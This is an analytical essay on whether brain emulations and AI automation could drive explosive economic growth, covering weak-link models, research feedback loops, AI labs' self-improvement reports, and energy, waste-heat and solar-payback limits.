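In the 1960s the economist William Baumol used live music to show how this happens. Four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet as they did in Beethoven's day, but their pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. This is called the Baumol effect. Activities whose productivity grows slowly cost relatively more over time and usually take up more of people's spending.

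Suppose each baker in a town makes 100 loaves a day and each barber gives 20 haircuts. Both earn the same, so a haircut costs as much as five loaves. Then better ovens let each baker make 1,000 loaves a day. Barbers still give 20 haircuts, but they will leave for the bakeries unless their pay rises as much as the bakers' pay, so a haircut now costs as much as 50 loaves.

If the townspeople still want five loaves for every haircut, about 41 bakers have to become barbers. The town then gets 82% more bread and haircuts, even though baking is ten times as productive. If baking needed no workers and all hundred people cut hair, output would only double.

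### Weak links

The town has a ceiling because its people won't accept extra bread in place of haircuts. Economists can express this with σ, the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti call the scarce tasks weak links. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

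The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5:

new output / old output = 1 / (s₁/m₁ + s₂/m₂ + ...)

Each s is a task's share of output by value, and each m is the factor by which the economy does more of that task. If tasks with a total share s become free and the rest do not improve, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Similarly, removing a two-minute leg from a 100-minute journey still leaves 98 minutes of travel.

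Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Unlimited free software would therefore add only about 2% to output. If unlimited free labour expanded 95% of the economy while the other 5% stayed fixed, total output could grow at most 20-fold, or just over four doublings. An economy that doubled every month would reach that limit in its fifth month. For it to keep doubling for a full year, the work that stays slow could account for no more than $1 in every $4,096 of today's output.

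For other values of σ, the factor is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ).

| Share of output that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One-third (desk work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

Jones and Tonetti set σ between tasks at 0.3. At that value, even free labour for 95% of output gives less than two doublings. They base their choice on studies of how easily equipment replaces workers, most of which find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ between tasks, because the estimates also reflect businesses automating more tasks when wages are high. They also see the falling income share of computers as a sign that σ is below 1. That evidence comes from data released in 2024,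 before the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, so it may not describe the current boom.

The table understates the gains because it assumes that nobody changes jobs. The one-third in its second row is Jones and Tonetti's rough figure for cognitive work, which is half of everything that labour earns. If all the displaced office workers took up manual jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output at σ = 0.3 would rise by 48% instead of 19%. Job changes also explain why Erdil and Besiroglu got a hundredfold rise from automating 90% of tasks at σ = 0.5, when the rise would be tenfold if nobody changed jobs.

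### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti studied how much automation had contributed to past growth, using official data on American private business from 1950 to 2023. They also looked at agriculture and four industries. In their model, either people or machines do each task, whichever costs less.

No statistical office records which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list about 100 tasks that an industry needed both in 1950 and today, and estimate how automated each one was at various dates. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

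A business gains nothing at the moment it automates a task, because it switches when the machine costs exactly as much as the worker. The gain comes afterward, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. This faster improvement accounts for nearly all the growth in productivity (the output growth that extra labour and equipment don't explain), which averaged 1.2% a year.

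They then calculated that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines and people improved at their actual rates, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. Machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did in 1950, but those tasks would have become so cheap that machines' share of income fell almost to zero, and further improvements would then have hardly mattered.

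This result assumes that weak links exist and doesn't test this. It also depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If businesses automated only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the machines' estimated lead over people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth. In the January 2026 version, they put the loss at essentially all productivity growth and called ChatGPT's estimates the key "weak link" in their results.

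The loss also depends on σ. It is 57% at a σ of 0.1 and 134% at 0.5. A loss of 134% would mean that productivity would have fallen without further automation, which is hard to believe. If σ is really as high as 0.5, ChatGPT probably overestimated the speed of automation. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes "around half" of past economic growth to automation, but economic growth also includes the contribution of extra equipment and workers.

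### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti project future growth with a model in which automation speeds up research, which then leads to more automation. In their first simulation, machines keep improving as they have in American business generally. Growth of income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is just 13% higher than on the old trend.

In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their lead over people grew by 9.5% a year. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. With the newer settings in Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in this simulation reaches 13% by 2040, at which rate the economy still takes five or six years to double.

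The dates in the fast simulation are less meaningful than the intervals between them, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the real long-run rate. It is better read as showing that growth explodes about 40 years after machines throughout the economy start to improve like computers.

The slow simulation is very close to a tipping point. Jones and Tonetti calculate how strongly growth feeds on itself, which for their settings is roughly

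(0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

The automation rate is the fraction of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ). If the result is above 1, growth eventually explodes. The result is just below 1 with their automation rate of 1.7%, but would be just above 1 with a rate of 1.8%. Raising σ to 0.5 would bring it to 1.3, and in the January version it was above 1. The slow simulation is therefore weak evidence about the distant future, although growth over the next few decades is slow whether the result is just above or just below 1.

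The 0.5% in the formula is the yearly rate at which people get better at their tasks. Jones and Tonetti chose it "via introspection". The figure matters most if people must always do some of the tasks, because growth then eventually falls to about that rate.

### Objections to the simulations

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks by a fixed formula, while real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, supports this with another model, in which machines learn from data. In that model, when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, investment shifts toward the tasks with the least data, and automation spreads fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect.

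Coey also doubts that settings taken from the past 40 years or more still hold after the past three to five years of AI progress. He suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that grows with investment. This would directly address the main limit on growth in the simulations, the slow growth of human labour.

A different objection accepts the model but not its timetable. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor responds to a version with a σ of 0.2 and argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The blogger expects robots capable of general labour around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. On this view, nearly all the disagreement with Jones is about when such robots will arrive. Jones can point to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the American defence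 research agency DARPA held a race for them in 2005.

For an economy of ems, this second objection is the more important one, since the question there is what happens after such workers exist.

### What AI has done to programming

Programming is a partial test of weak links, because AI has sped up one part of the job far more than the rest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

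The formula for σ = 0.5 reproduces these numbers if writing code made up about 36% of the cost of a release and everything else went on at its old pace. That share is plausible, since people also have to decide what to build, check the code and talk to customers. But the numbers may have other explanations, such as programmers using AI mostly for code of little value, or companies needing to reorganise before releases catch up.

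Radiology is a similar case. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are more radiologists today and they earn more. Jones explains that radiologists do more than read scans. Automating three-quarters of a job can raise the pay of the person who does the remaining quarter.

Imas at first wrote, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, that the productivity gains found in studies of individual workers and firms were not yet visible in national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, he wrote that they were beginning to appear.

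AI leaves parts of a job undone partly because the last improvements in its performance are expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) examined small and medium-sized image-recognition systems and found that, in nearly all of them, doubling the data, computing power and model size together less than doubled performance. A company may therefore stop at partial automation and keep a person for the difficult cases.

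Ems would not leave this kind of work for people to do. A copy of a good programmer could write the code, review it and discuss it with the customer, and a copy of a radiologist could do everything a radiologist does at a screen. The releases in Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study lagged mainly because of work that ems could do. Downloads are different because they depend on how many programs people have time to use.

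### When the new worker is a human mind

Jones illustrates weak links, the slow tasks that limit total output, with a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while "we humans must still decide what matrix to invert". An em mathematician could make that decision too. In Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks that only people can do limit growth, but good ems with suitable bodies would be able to do all of them almost at once. The economy would then go straight to their case of full automation, an AK economy, where output is proportional to capital and growth can explode.

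The value of σ would then matter much less. If the town had ten times as many bakers, barbers, ovens and barber's chairs, it would have ten times as much bread and ten times as many haircuts, even though its people refuse to swap one for the other. A low σ limits the gain only when some things increase without the others. σ would still matter if ems became cheap much faster than their equipment did, because each em would then have very little to work with.

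Ems would also improve faster than the people they replaced. A person in the model improves by 0.5% a year. An em's skills might improve no faster, but if the cost of computing halves every two years, so does the hardware cost of an hour of its work.

How much ems would raise output depends heavily on whether they have good robot bodies. If they could do only desk work and displaced workers stayed idle, output would rise by 19% at a σ of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5. An em would know how to use a hand, but somebody would still have to build one with a good enough grip and sense of touch. The Bayesian Investor blogger thinks that fairly ordinary hardware engineering is now the main thing holding robots back. If so, good bodies might be available before the first em. Some physical jobs need very little new hardware. For example, an em could drive a car that has cameras and electronic controls, and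 would bring a human driver's judgement to unusual situations.

Jones and Tonetti list five jobs that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades: helping a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. An em could negotiate by telephone without a body, and with a good one it could do the rewiring. It could also nurse and teach if patients and parents accepted it. Fans of professional sport pay to watch human bodies. Customers' preferences, rather than the demands of the work, make the remaining jobs difficult for ems.

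### What ems could not speed up

Some work would stay slow even with unlimited skilled labour. Such work limits growth only if the economy needs it to make more computers, robots, factories and power stations, and otherwise it mostly changes prices.

| Why the work stays slow | Examples that could limit growth | Examples that mostly change prices |
|---|---|---|
| A physical process takes a fixed time | Making chips, curing concrete | Growing crops, ageing whisky |
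| The law requires a person | Approving each new factory | Sitting on a jury, holding office |
| Customers want a person | Deals that human owners will make only with other people | Live music, sport, kindergarten |

#### Fixed durations

Ems can think a thousand times faster than people, but concrete still takes just as long to set. If a process can run in many places at once, its duration only delays growth, as a wait for a permit does. A three-month wait for every piece of equipment, about as long as a chip spends in the plant, would lengthen the economy's doubling time from one month to about ten weeks, or from one year to 14 months.

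Slow processes matter even less when they affect only consumers. Wheat takes months to ripen, but ems don't eat, so the growing season affects the price of bread but not how fast factories can multiply. If the economy doubled every month, twelve-year-old whisky would become very scarce, because no distillery could have made enough of it twelve years earlier, and people would pay more for it or drink something else.

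Tests are harder to classify. Nobody can find out in a week whether a new alloy lasts ten years, however many engineers are available. Builders could often avoid the wait by using materials they already know or by making parts thicker than necessary. They would lose some efficiency but could keep building. Experiments needed to develop new technology are a separate problem, because they slow research.

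#### Work that the law reserves for people

A law requiring a human to approve each new factory and data centre would eventually limit growth as a fixed quota of permits would. If such approvals take up 1% of all human working time today, people could approve only 100 times as many a year, even if they did nothing else.

A small change in the rule could remove this ceiling. If one official could approve an entire district, or approve a standard design once for all its copies, the same people could oversee a far larger economy. The ceiling depends on whether the required hours rise with output, not on how many jobs the law protects. A country could reserve every seat in parliament and on every jury for biological humans without slowing its factories, as long as business disputes could go to faster courts or private arbitrators.

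Liability can have a similar effect without an outright ban. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) assumes that the costs of checking AI's work, insuring against its mistakes and fitting it into a business leave only about 48% of tasks open to replacement. At a σ of 0.5, making those tasks free would not quite double output. Ems might face lower costs of this kind because employers already know how to supervise and check human workers. It is harder to predict whether a court would accept an em's signature.

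#### Services that people want from people

Many people watch human chess champions although computers play far better. Jones similarly expects people to keep valuing art, music and sport because other people provide them. In the cautious version of his 2001 model, Hanson left 5% of work to people for reasons like this, which slowed growth by a third. He implicitly set σ to 1. If σ were 0.5, the same 5% would limit output to 20 times its starting level, which would seem to rule out an em era of 12 or more doublings.

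But that ceiling is based on the assumption that factories need human services as an input. A robot factory doesn't need concerts, for example. If its owner spends a lot on concert tickets, the musicians can spend or invest the money, and the concert itself uses little steel or computing power, so the factory can keep making robots at the same speed. Expensive human services slow the growth of machines only if they lead people to consume more machine-made goods and invest less.

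Slow-growing human services could still reduce the measured growth of world product, because statisticians weight each part of the economy by its share of spending. If half of all spending went on human services that never grew, and everything else doubled every month, measured output would at first double only every two months, even though the number of machines was still doubling every month.

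## Whether more researchers would make growth keep accelerating

A robot factory that doubles every month will keep doubling at that rate if the robots stay the same. If some ems do research, the robots improve, and the next doubling may take only three weeks. Hanson forecasts that growth will jump to a much higher rate and then stay roughly steady. In several growth models, the rate itself keeps rising, which is a stronger claim than Hanson's and needs separate evidence.

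Growth can accelerate slowly. Suppose an AK economy's stock of machines initially doubles every year, while its technology improves by 1% a year. Each improvement lets the same machines build slightly more machines, so their growth rate also rises by 1% a year. After three years, the doubling time has fallen from 52 weeks to just over 50, and it would take almost 250 years to fall to a month. If technology improved by 35% a year, about as fast as computer prices fall in Hanson's 2001 model, the doubling time would fall to a month in seven years. For an em era of a year or two, how fast growth accelerates matters more than whether it accelerates.

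### The equation for ideas

Economists usually describe research with an equation like this:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ / A^h

A is the level of technology and R is the number of researchers. If λ (lambda) is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent h measures how much harder new ideas get to find as technology advances.

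Technology grows at a steady rate when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which gives

growth rate of A = (λ/h) × growth rate of R

Trammell and Korinek take λ/h to be about one-third, based on the study by Bloom and colleagues. At that value, a research workforce that grows 3% a year improves technology by 1% a year, and each time technology doubles, sustaining the same growth rate takes eight times as many researchers. This would explain why the rate of technological progress in the leading economies has stayed roughly constant for more than a century even though the number of researchers has grown greatly.

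A growing economy of ems can buy more researchers with its extra output, which today's economy can't simply do. Those researchers improve technology, which raises output and pays for still more researchers. Whether growth accelerates depends on how much further improvement each improvement in technology produces through this loop.

Suppose first that ems can do research but people still have to do the other work. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, which pays for 1% more em researchers, who eventually improve technology by another third of a per cent. The next round adds a ninth of a per cent, and the total comes to 1.5%. Growth is 50% faster than before, but it doesn't keep accelerating.

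If ems also do the production, and land earns 5% of income, reinvestment eventually turns a 1% improvement in technology into about 20% more output. The economy can then afford 20% more researchers, who improve technology by another 6% or 7%, so each round of improvement is bigger than the last. Even with the cautious exponents from Hanson's 2001 model, which add up to 0.77, a 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of about 1.4%.

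This reasoning underlies Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for accelerating growth, which is that the returns to reproducible inputs and to research must add up to more than 1. Ems meet this condition mainly because they can do ordinary work in addition to research. Growth is steady in Hanson's main model because he assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate no matter how many ems there are.

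### Hanson's learning-by-doing variant

Hanson did try dropping that assumption. In a variant of the 2001 model, technology improves with practice instead of with time. A 1% increase in everything the economy has ever produced improves general technology by φ per cent, and a 1% increase in accumulated experience with computers lowers their price by ψ per cent. With his other numbers unchanged, steady growth is

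growth of Y = a × growth of H / (0.5 − φ − c / (1 − ψ))

As before, H is the human population, a is the exponent on human work and c is the exponent on computer work. Hanson chose φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89 so that the economy again doubled every 16 years before machines took any human jobs. He then moved a little work from people to machines. The table adds two intermediate steps to his results.

| Exponent on human work | Bottom of the fraction | Doubling time |
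|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.087 | 16 years |
| 0.245 | 0.042 | 8 years |
| 0.242 | 0.015 | 2.8 years |
| 0.241 | 0.006 | 13 months |
| 0.24 | −0.003 | no steady rate |

The doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months before machines have taken over 4% of human work. At 4%, the denominator is negative, so the formula no longer applies, and growth accelerates without limit. In the version with fixed technological progress, the same change from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time only to 14 years.

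The 13-month result is too sensitive to be a good forecast. Rounding φ and ψ to two decimal places raises it to almost 15 months. Most of this sensitivity comes from ψ. If people spend 1% more on computers, they first get 1% more computers. The extra experience makes computers 0.89% cheaper, so the same budget buys 0.89% more, which lowers the price again, and so on until people have about 9% more computers. This feedback multiplies the effect of moving work from people to computers by about nine.

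Hanson got the 0.89 by assuming that experience with computers explains the whole fall in their price. If half of the effect had other causes, such as discoveries in physics that would have happened anyway, machines could take over about half of all human work before steady growth became impossible. The formula also gives only the growth rate at which the economy would eventually settle. At 4.3% growth, the world's accumulated experience equals about 23 years of current output, so a sudden burst of production would take some time to add much to it. The variant does show that an economy can be close to a tipping point while its growth looks ordinary. In the rest of the paper, Hanson assumed fixed technological progress to keep his estimates conservative.

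*Data-Driven Automation* presents a more recent model of learning by doing, in which production generates the data that machines learn from. Farboodi, Koh and Xia find that if capital is fixed, people's share of tasks shrinks ever more slowly. If the economy can build more capital, however, output becomes infinite at a finite date, even if extra data has steeply diminishing returns and capital wears out quickly.

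### Infinite output at a finite date

Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date. An AK economy with steadily improving technology is an example. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date, as it does on Roodman's curve.

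Aghion and colleagues get a Type II explosion if machines do all research and existing ideas make new ones easier to find. They also get one without full automation, if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. Trammell and Korinek give the same condition in a simpler form:

m / (1 − k) > h

Here k is the exponent on machines in production and m is the exponent on machines in research. If λ/h is one-third and machines do half of all research tasks (m = 1/2), they must do more than five-sixths of production tasks (k > 5/6) for growth to keep accelerating. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, growth in a partly automated economy doesn't keep accelerating, because the tasks left to people hold it back. If machines do everything in production and land isn't a constraint, any useful contribution from machines to research is enough to keep growth accelerating.

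No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so some part of the model has to fail first. Aghion and colleagues suggest several ways this could happen. Ideas may run out, and better researchers can't help with that. They write that AI might solve a problem with the fishermen without changing "what is in the pond". Trammell and Korinek point out that if there are only so many technologies to discover, h must eventually rise without limit. An essential natural resource could also become the bottleneck. Growth would then depend on finding ways to use that resource better, and if λ is below h, growth would eventually slow down, even with ems doing all the work.

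Laws of nature also limit some technologies much more than others. Aghion and colleagues compare a British wartime computer with a supercomputer of 2016 and find that computing became about a hundred billion times faster. Power plants became only modestly more efficient, and physics limits how much more they can improve. But an economy can still build more power plants even if their efficiency never improves. The objection therefore rules out infinite output, but it doesn't rule out an ordinary AK economy that doubles every year or even every month.

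If the models are right about the feedback, the prediction of a steady monthly doubling is also doubtful. The economy would have to accelerate to that pace and then hold it, and nothing in the equation for ideas stops the acceleration there.

### Duplicated work, slow experiments and scarce computers

Bloom and colleagues estimated the ratio λ/h, but Trammell and Korinek note that the data can't show whether both numbers are large or both are small. This matters a great deal for an em economy. Suppose technology is improving by 1% a year when the number of researchers rises a thousandfold and then stays there. All three rows of the table have a λ/h of one-third.

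| λ | h | Technology growth at first | Time for technology to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1,000% a year | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 32% a year | 4 years |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 2% a year | 39 years |

In the last row, ems would hardly affect technology before the em era ended. Some economists go further and assume that progress has a maximum speed no matter how many people work on it, perhaps because each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Technology would then improve at a constant rate, and growth would accelerate as slowly as in the example with 1% a year.

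As research expands, an employer could copy the best ems instead of hiring people who are less and less suited to the work. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that λ/h would be about three-fifths without this decline in average ability. Doubling technology would then take about three times as many researchers, rather than eight times as many. An em that has spent years learning a field can also be copied with its knowledge, so the long training that modern science requires has to happen only once.

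Employers could also avoid duplication by running the same researchers faster. One very fast team would cost about as much as many ordinary ones, and it wouldn't repeat its own work. Trammell and Korinek suggest that extra computing could go into larger AI systems that hold more ideas together. Ems lack this advantage, because each em is still one human-sized mind that has to explain its ideas to others.

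Fast thinking helps much less when researchers have to wait for results. If experiments take up a tenth of a project's time, researchers who think a thousand times faster finish it just under ten times faster. If experiments take up half the time, they finish it just under twice as fast. More laboratories would let them run more experiments at once, but a fatigue test on a turbine blade or a trial of a new crop would take as long as before. Some knowledge also comes only from using products in ordinary life. Trammell and Korinek think it may accumulate in proportion to the size of the economy, not the number of researchers. If so, the need for this knowledge would slow an em economy less than an AI laboratory, because the whole em economy is growing fast.

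Em researchers would also need computers that could otherwise run ems building factories. The world has about ten million researchers, so a thousandfold increase means ten billion ems. On the lower estimate of what an em needs, the AI chips that existed in January 2026 could run about 56 million. If the number of computers doubled every month, reaching ten billion would take seven and a half months, even if every em did research. On the higher estimate, those chips would barely add to the existing number of researchers.

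Companies also need a reason to pay for the research. An inventor usually profits only until somebody invents something better, so if inventions arrive too quickly, nobody recovers the cost. Aghion and colleagues built a model in which machines do the first step of each invention and people do the second. Speeding up the first step makes the second less profitable, and growth can slow or even stop. Ems could do both steps, which removes the mismatch in speed, but companies would still need to earn back their investment. Governments could still pay for research that companies wouldn't.

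### Evidence from AI research

AI companies are an early example of this kind of feedback because they already use their product to improve it. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. In his model, both capability and efficiency have to improve fast enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research that a given amount of computing yields on those tasks.

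If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people delay the rest. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing. Tadepalli estimates a return for each, which is how many times it doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Both returns must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. He estimates 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, and the 95% interval for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52.

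Progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this figure isn't the probability that it will happen, since the data are noisy and describe past AI development. The simulations also leave out one of the main brakes on progress, the need for computers to run experiments and train new models. They count only the computers that run AI researchers. The result therefore suggests only that AI researchers might be numerous enough to sustain an acceleration if nothing else held them up.

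Ems of good researchers would meet the capability condition almost at once. Making them more efficient would be harder, because an em has to keep behaving like its original, while AI developers can replace a model with a completely different one. Programmers could look for ways to simulate the same brain with less computation, and the gap between the two estimates of an em's computing needs suggests that they might reduce it by a factor of a thousand. That is only ten doublings of efficiency, and after that most of the improvement would have to come from hardware.

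Hardware research has an unusually good record. Trammell and Korinek calculate a λ/h of about 5 for computer chips, provided that the industry didn't benefit much from research elsewhere. With a ratio that high, research on chips could easily sustain an acceleration, though a better design doesn't help until a plant has made the chips.

AI companies' reports about their own work are mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

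At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But Kavukcuoglu did not claim that self-improvement runs on its own, as Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*.

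The two accounts are compatible. Four releases in five weeks show that the lab can finish products quickly, but they don't show that capability is rising faster than before. AI could also be doing a lot of useful research while progress stays steady, because the equation for ideas implies that a lab needs more and more research to keep the same pace. The October finding is therefore good evidence that no runaway acceleration had begun, but weak evidence that AI was contributing little.

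Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. But code is only one input to research, and Anthropic also says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people. Ems could take over the decisions that people still make at AI companies, but they would have to wait as long as people do for a training run to finish.

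## Energy, heat and raw materials

Copying more emulated workers and factories does not increase the sunlight reaching Earth. The supply of energy and the planet's ability to shed heat limit how large the economy can become. Its growth rate depends partly on how long a new power source takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. For this reason, an economy might be unable to double every month even if it could still grow a thousandfold before running short of sunlight.

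### How many doublings are left

The world used a little over 600 exajoules of energy in 2025, an average of about 19 terawatts, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Trammell and Korinek point out that this is less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface. Growing 5,000-fold takes just over 12 doublings, so if every unit of output keeps needing as much energy as it does now, an economy on Earth could double about 12 more times before it needed all that sunlight. That would take a year at Hanson's pace, 12 years with yearly doublings, and about 250 years at today's rate of growth.

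Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, get 13 doublings because they count all the sunlight that meets the planet, including what clouds reflect and the air absorbs. Neither count includes the losses in solar panels. The best commercial modules turn just under 25% of sunlight into electricity, which removes two doublings. About two-thirds of today's energy supply is wasted as heat, but an economy that ran on electricity would avoid much of that waste, which adds back about one and a half doublings. Keeping the panels off the oceans removes almost two more. That leaves about ten doublings, which would require covering every field and forest with panels.

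If an em economy grew fast enough, fuel could replace sunlight for many doublings. Twelve monthly doublings would use about 310,000 exajoules in total, since most of the growth comes in the last few weeks. Nachtrieb and Smith put the coal still in the ground at 578,000 exajoules, so coal could in principle power the economy for the whole year. Burning that much would release as much carbon dioxide as several centuries of emissions at today's rate. With fusion power, the heavy hydrogen in seawater would last for more than 30 doublings, but the planet would become too hot long before then.

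Erdil and Besiroglu think physical limits are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth this century, because the limits are so far away. This seems right for growth of 30% a year, their threshold, since 12 doublings would take 32 years at that rate. But in Hanson's em era, the economy would double every month. A year of that growth would just fit within the supply of sunlight, while two years would fit only if output per unit of energy also rose about 4,000-fold.

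### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that this heat now averages 0.04 watts per square metre over the whole Earth. If energy use doubled every month, waste heat would grow 64-fold in six months, to about 2.5 watts per square metre. That is about four-fifths of the extra heating from all human influence on the climate between 1750 and 2025, which Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put at 3.1 watts per square metre.

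Balbi and Lingam estimate the resulting warming from the fact that a hotter planet radiates more. If Q is the waste heat per square metre, S the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre) and A the fraction of it that the Earth reflects (0.3), then

warming / present temperature = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1

with the present temperature measured from absolute zero, which makes it 288 degrees. The table applies their formula to an economy whose energy doesn't come from sunlight falling on the Earth.

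| Doublings of energy use | Waste heat, watts per square metre | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.8 °C |
| 9 | 20 | 6 °C |
| 10 | 41 | 12 °C |
| 12 | 164 | 40 °C |

The later rows happen to fall close to thresholds that Balbi and Lingam take from other research. Rapid warming of 6 °C might make ecosystems collapse worldwide. At 12 °C, large parts of the Earth could become uninhabitable for people and most other mammals, and at about 42 °C the planet could start losing its water to space. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the average surface temperature would reach boiling after a little over 14 doublings. They leave out the greenhouse effect, so they start from an Earth at −18 °C. Starting from the actual temperature brings boiling forward by about one doubling.

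The formula probably gives too little warming, because it assumes that the atmosphere and ice don't change as the planet warms. The 3.1 watts per square metre of heating that Forster and colleagues report has so far been accompanied by 1.37 °C of human-caused warming. That is about 50% more warming per watt than the formula predicts, and the oceans have not yet fully warmed in response.

That delay matters a great deal when growth is very fast. The heat from all 12 monthly doublings would warm the top 100 metres of the ocean by only about 2 °C. Air over land would warm sooner, and the rest of the warming would follow if energy use stayed that high. But the em era, as Hanson describes it, could end before most of the warming arrived. Yearly doublings would release 12 times as much heat on the way to the same level of energy use, so much more of the warming would occur while the economy was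 still growing.

Solar power on the ground partly avoids the heat limit, because the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. It adds heat only where panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected. For ideal panels that reflect nothing and turn all the light into power, Balbi and Lingam find 0.3 units of extra heat for each unit of power. For panels that are 25% efficient, the same reasoning gives 1.2 units, because they have to cover four times the area. This is still less than half of what a fusion plant would release if it turned 40% of its heat into electricity. Panels on dark ocean would add much less heat. All the power beamed down from space would add heat, because that energy would otherwise have missed the planet. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) also treats heat as the remaining limit on both fusion and solar power from space.

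Whether heat would stop an em economy depends on who makes the decisions. The thresholds of 6 and 12 °C concern living things. Hanson remarked in a 2012 talk that robots don't die without nature and so have somewhat less interest in preserving it. Computers run better in the cold, but ems could cool their buildings even when the heat outdoors would kill a person. The lower thresholds would limit growth only if biological people could enforce them or ems chose to respect them.

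### The energy payback bound

A solar panel has to run for some time before it has generated as much energy as its manufacture used. Call this payback time τ (tau), in years. If an economy spends all its electricity on making more panels, then each year it adds 1/τ panels for every panel it already has. Its energy supply grows at a continuous rate of 1/τ, so

shortest possible doubling time = τ × ln 2

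or about 0.69 τ. As with factories, the doubling time is shorter than the payback time because new panels help to make more. If only a fraction f of the energy goes into new panels, the doubling time is τ × ln 2 / f.

*Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts the current energy payback time of solar power systems at about a year, depending on the location. In an older edition, summarised in pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021), the same rooftop system had an energy payback time of 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada.

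| Energy payback time | Doubling time, all energy reinvested | Doubling time, half reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| 1.42 years (Canada, 2021) | 12 months | 24 months |
| 1 year (typical, 2026) | 8 months | 17 months |
| 0.44 years (India, 2021) | 4 months | 7 months |
| 0.12 years | 1 month | 2 months |

With current panels, an economy that ran on solar power could not double every month even if all its electricity went into making more panels. Estimates of how fast factories can copy themselves give a similar answer from separate evidence. Doubling every year is possible, at least in sunny places. The solar limit is optimistic, because the payback times leave out batteries for the night, power lines and the construction of new panel factories. Wear makes little difference, since panels last about 20 years.

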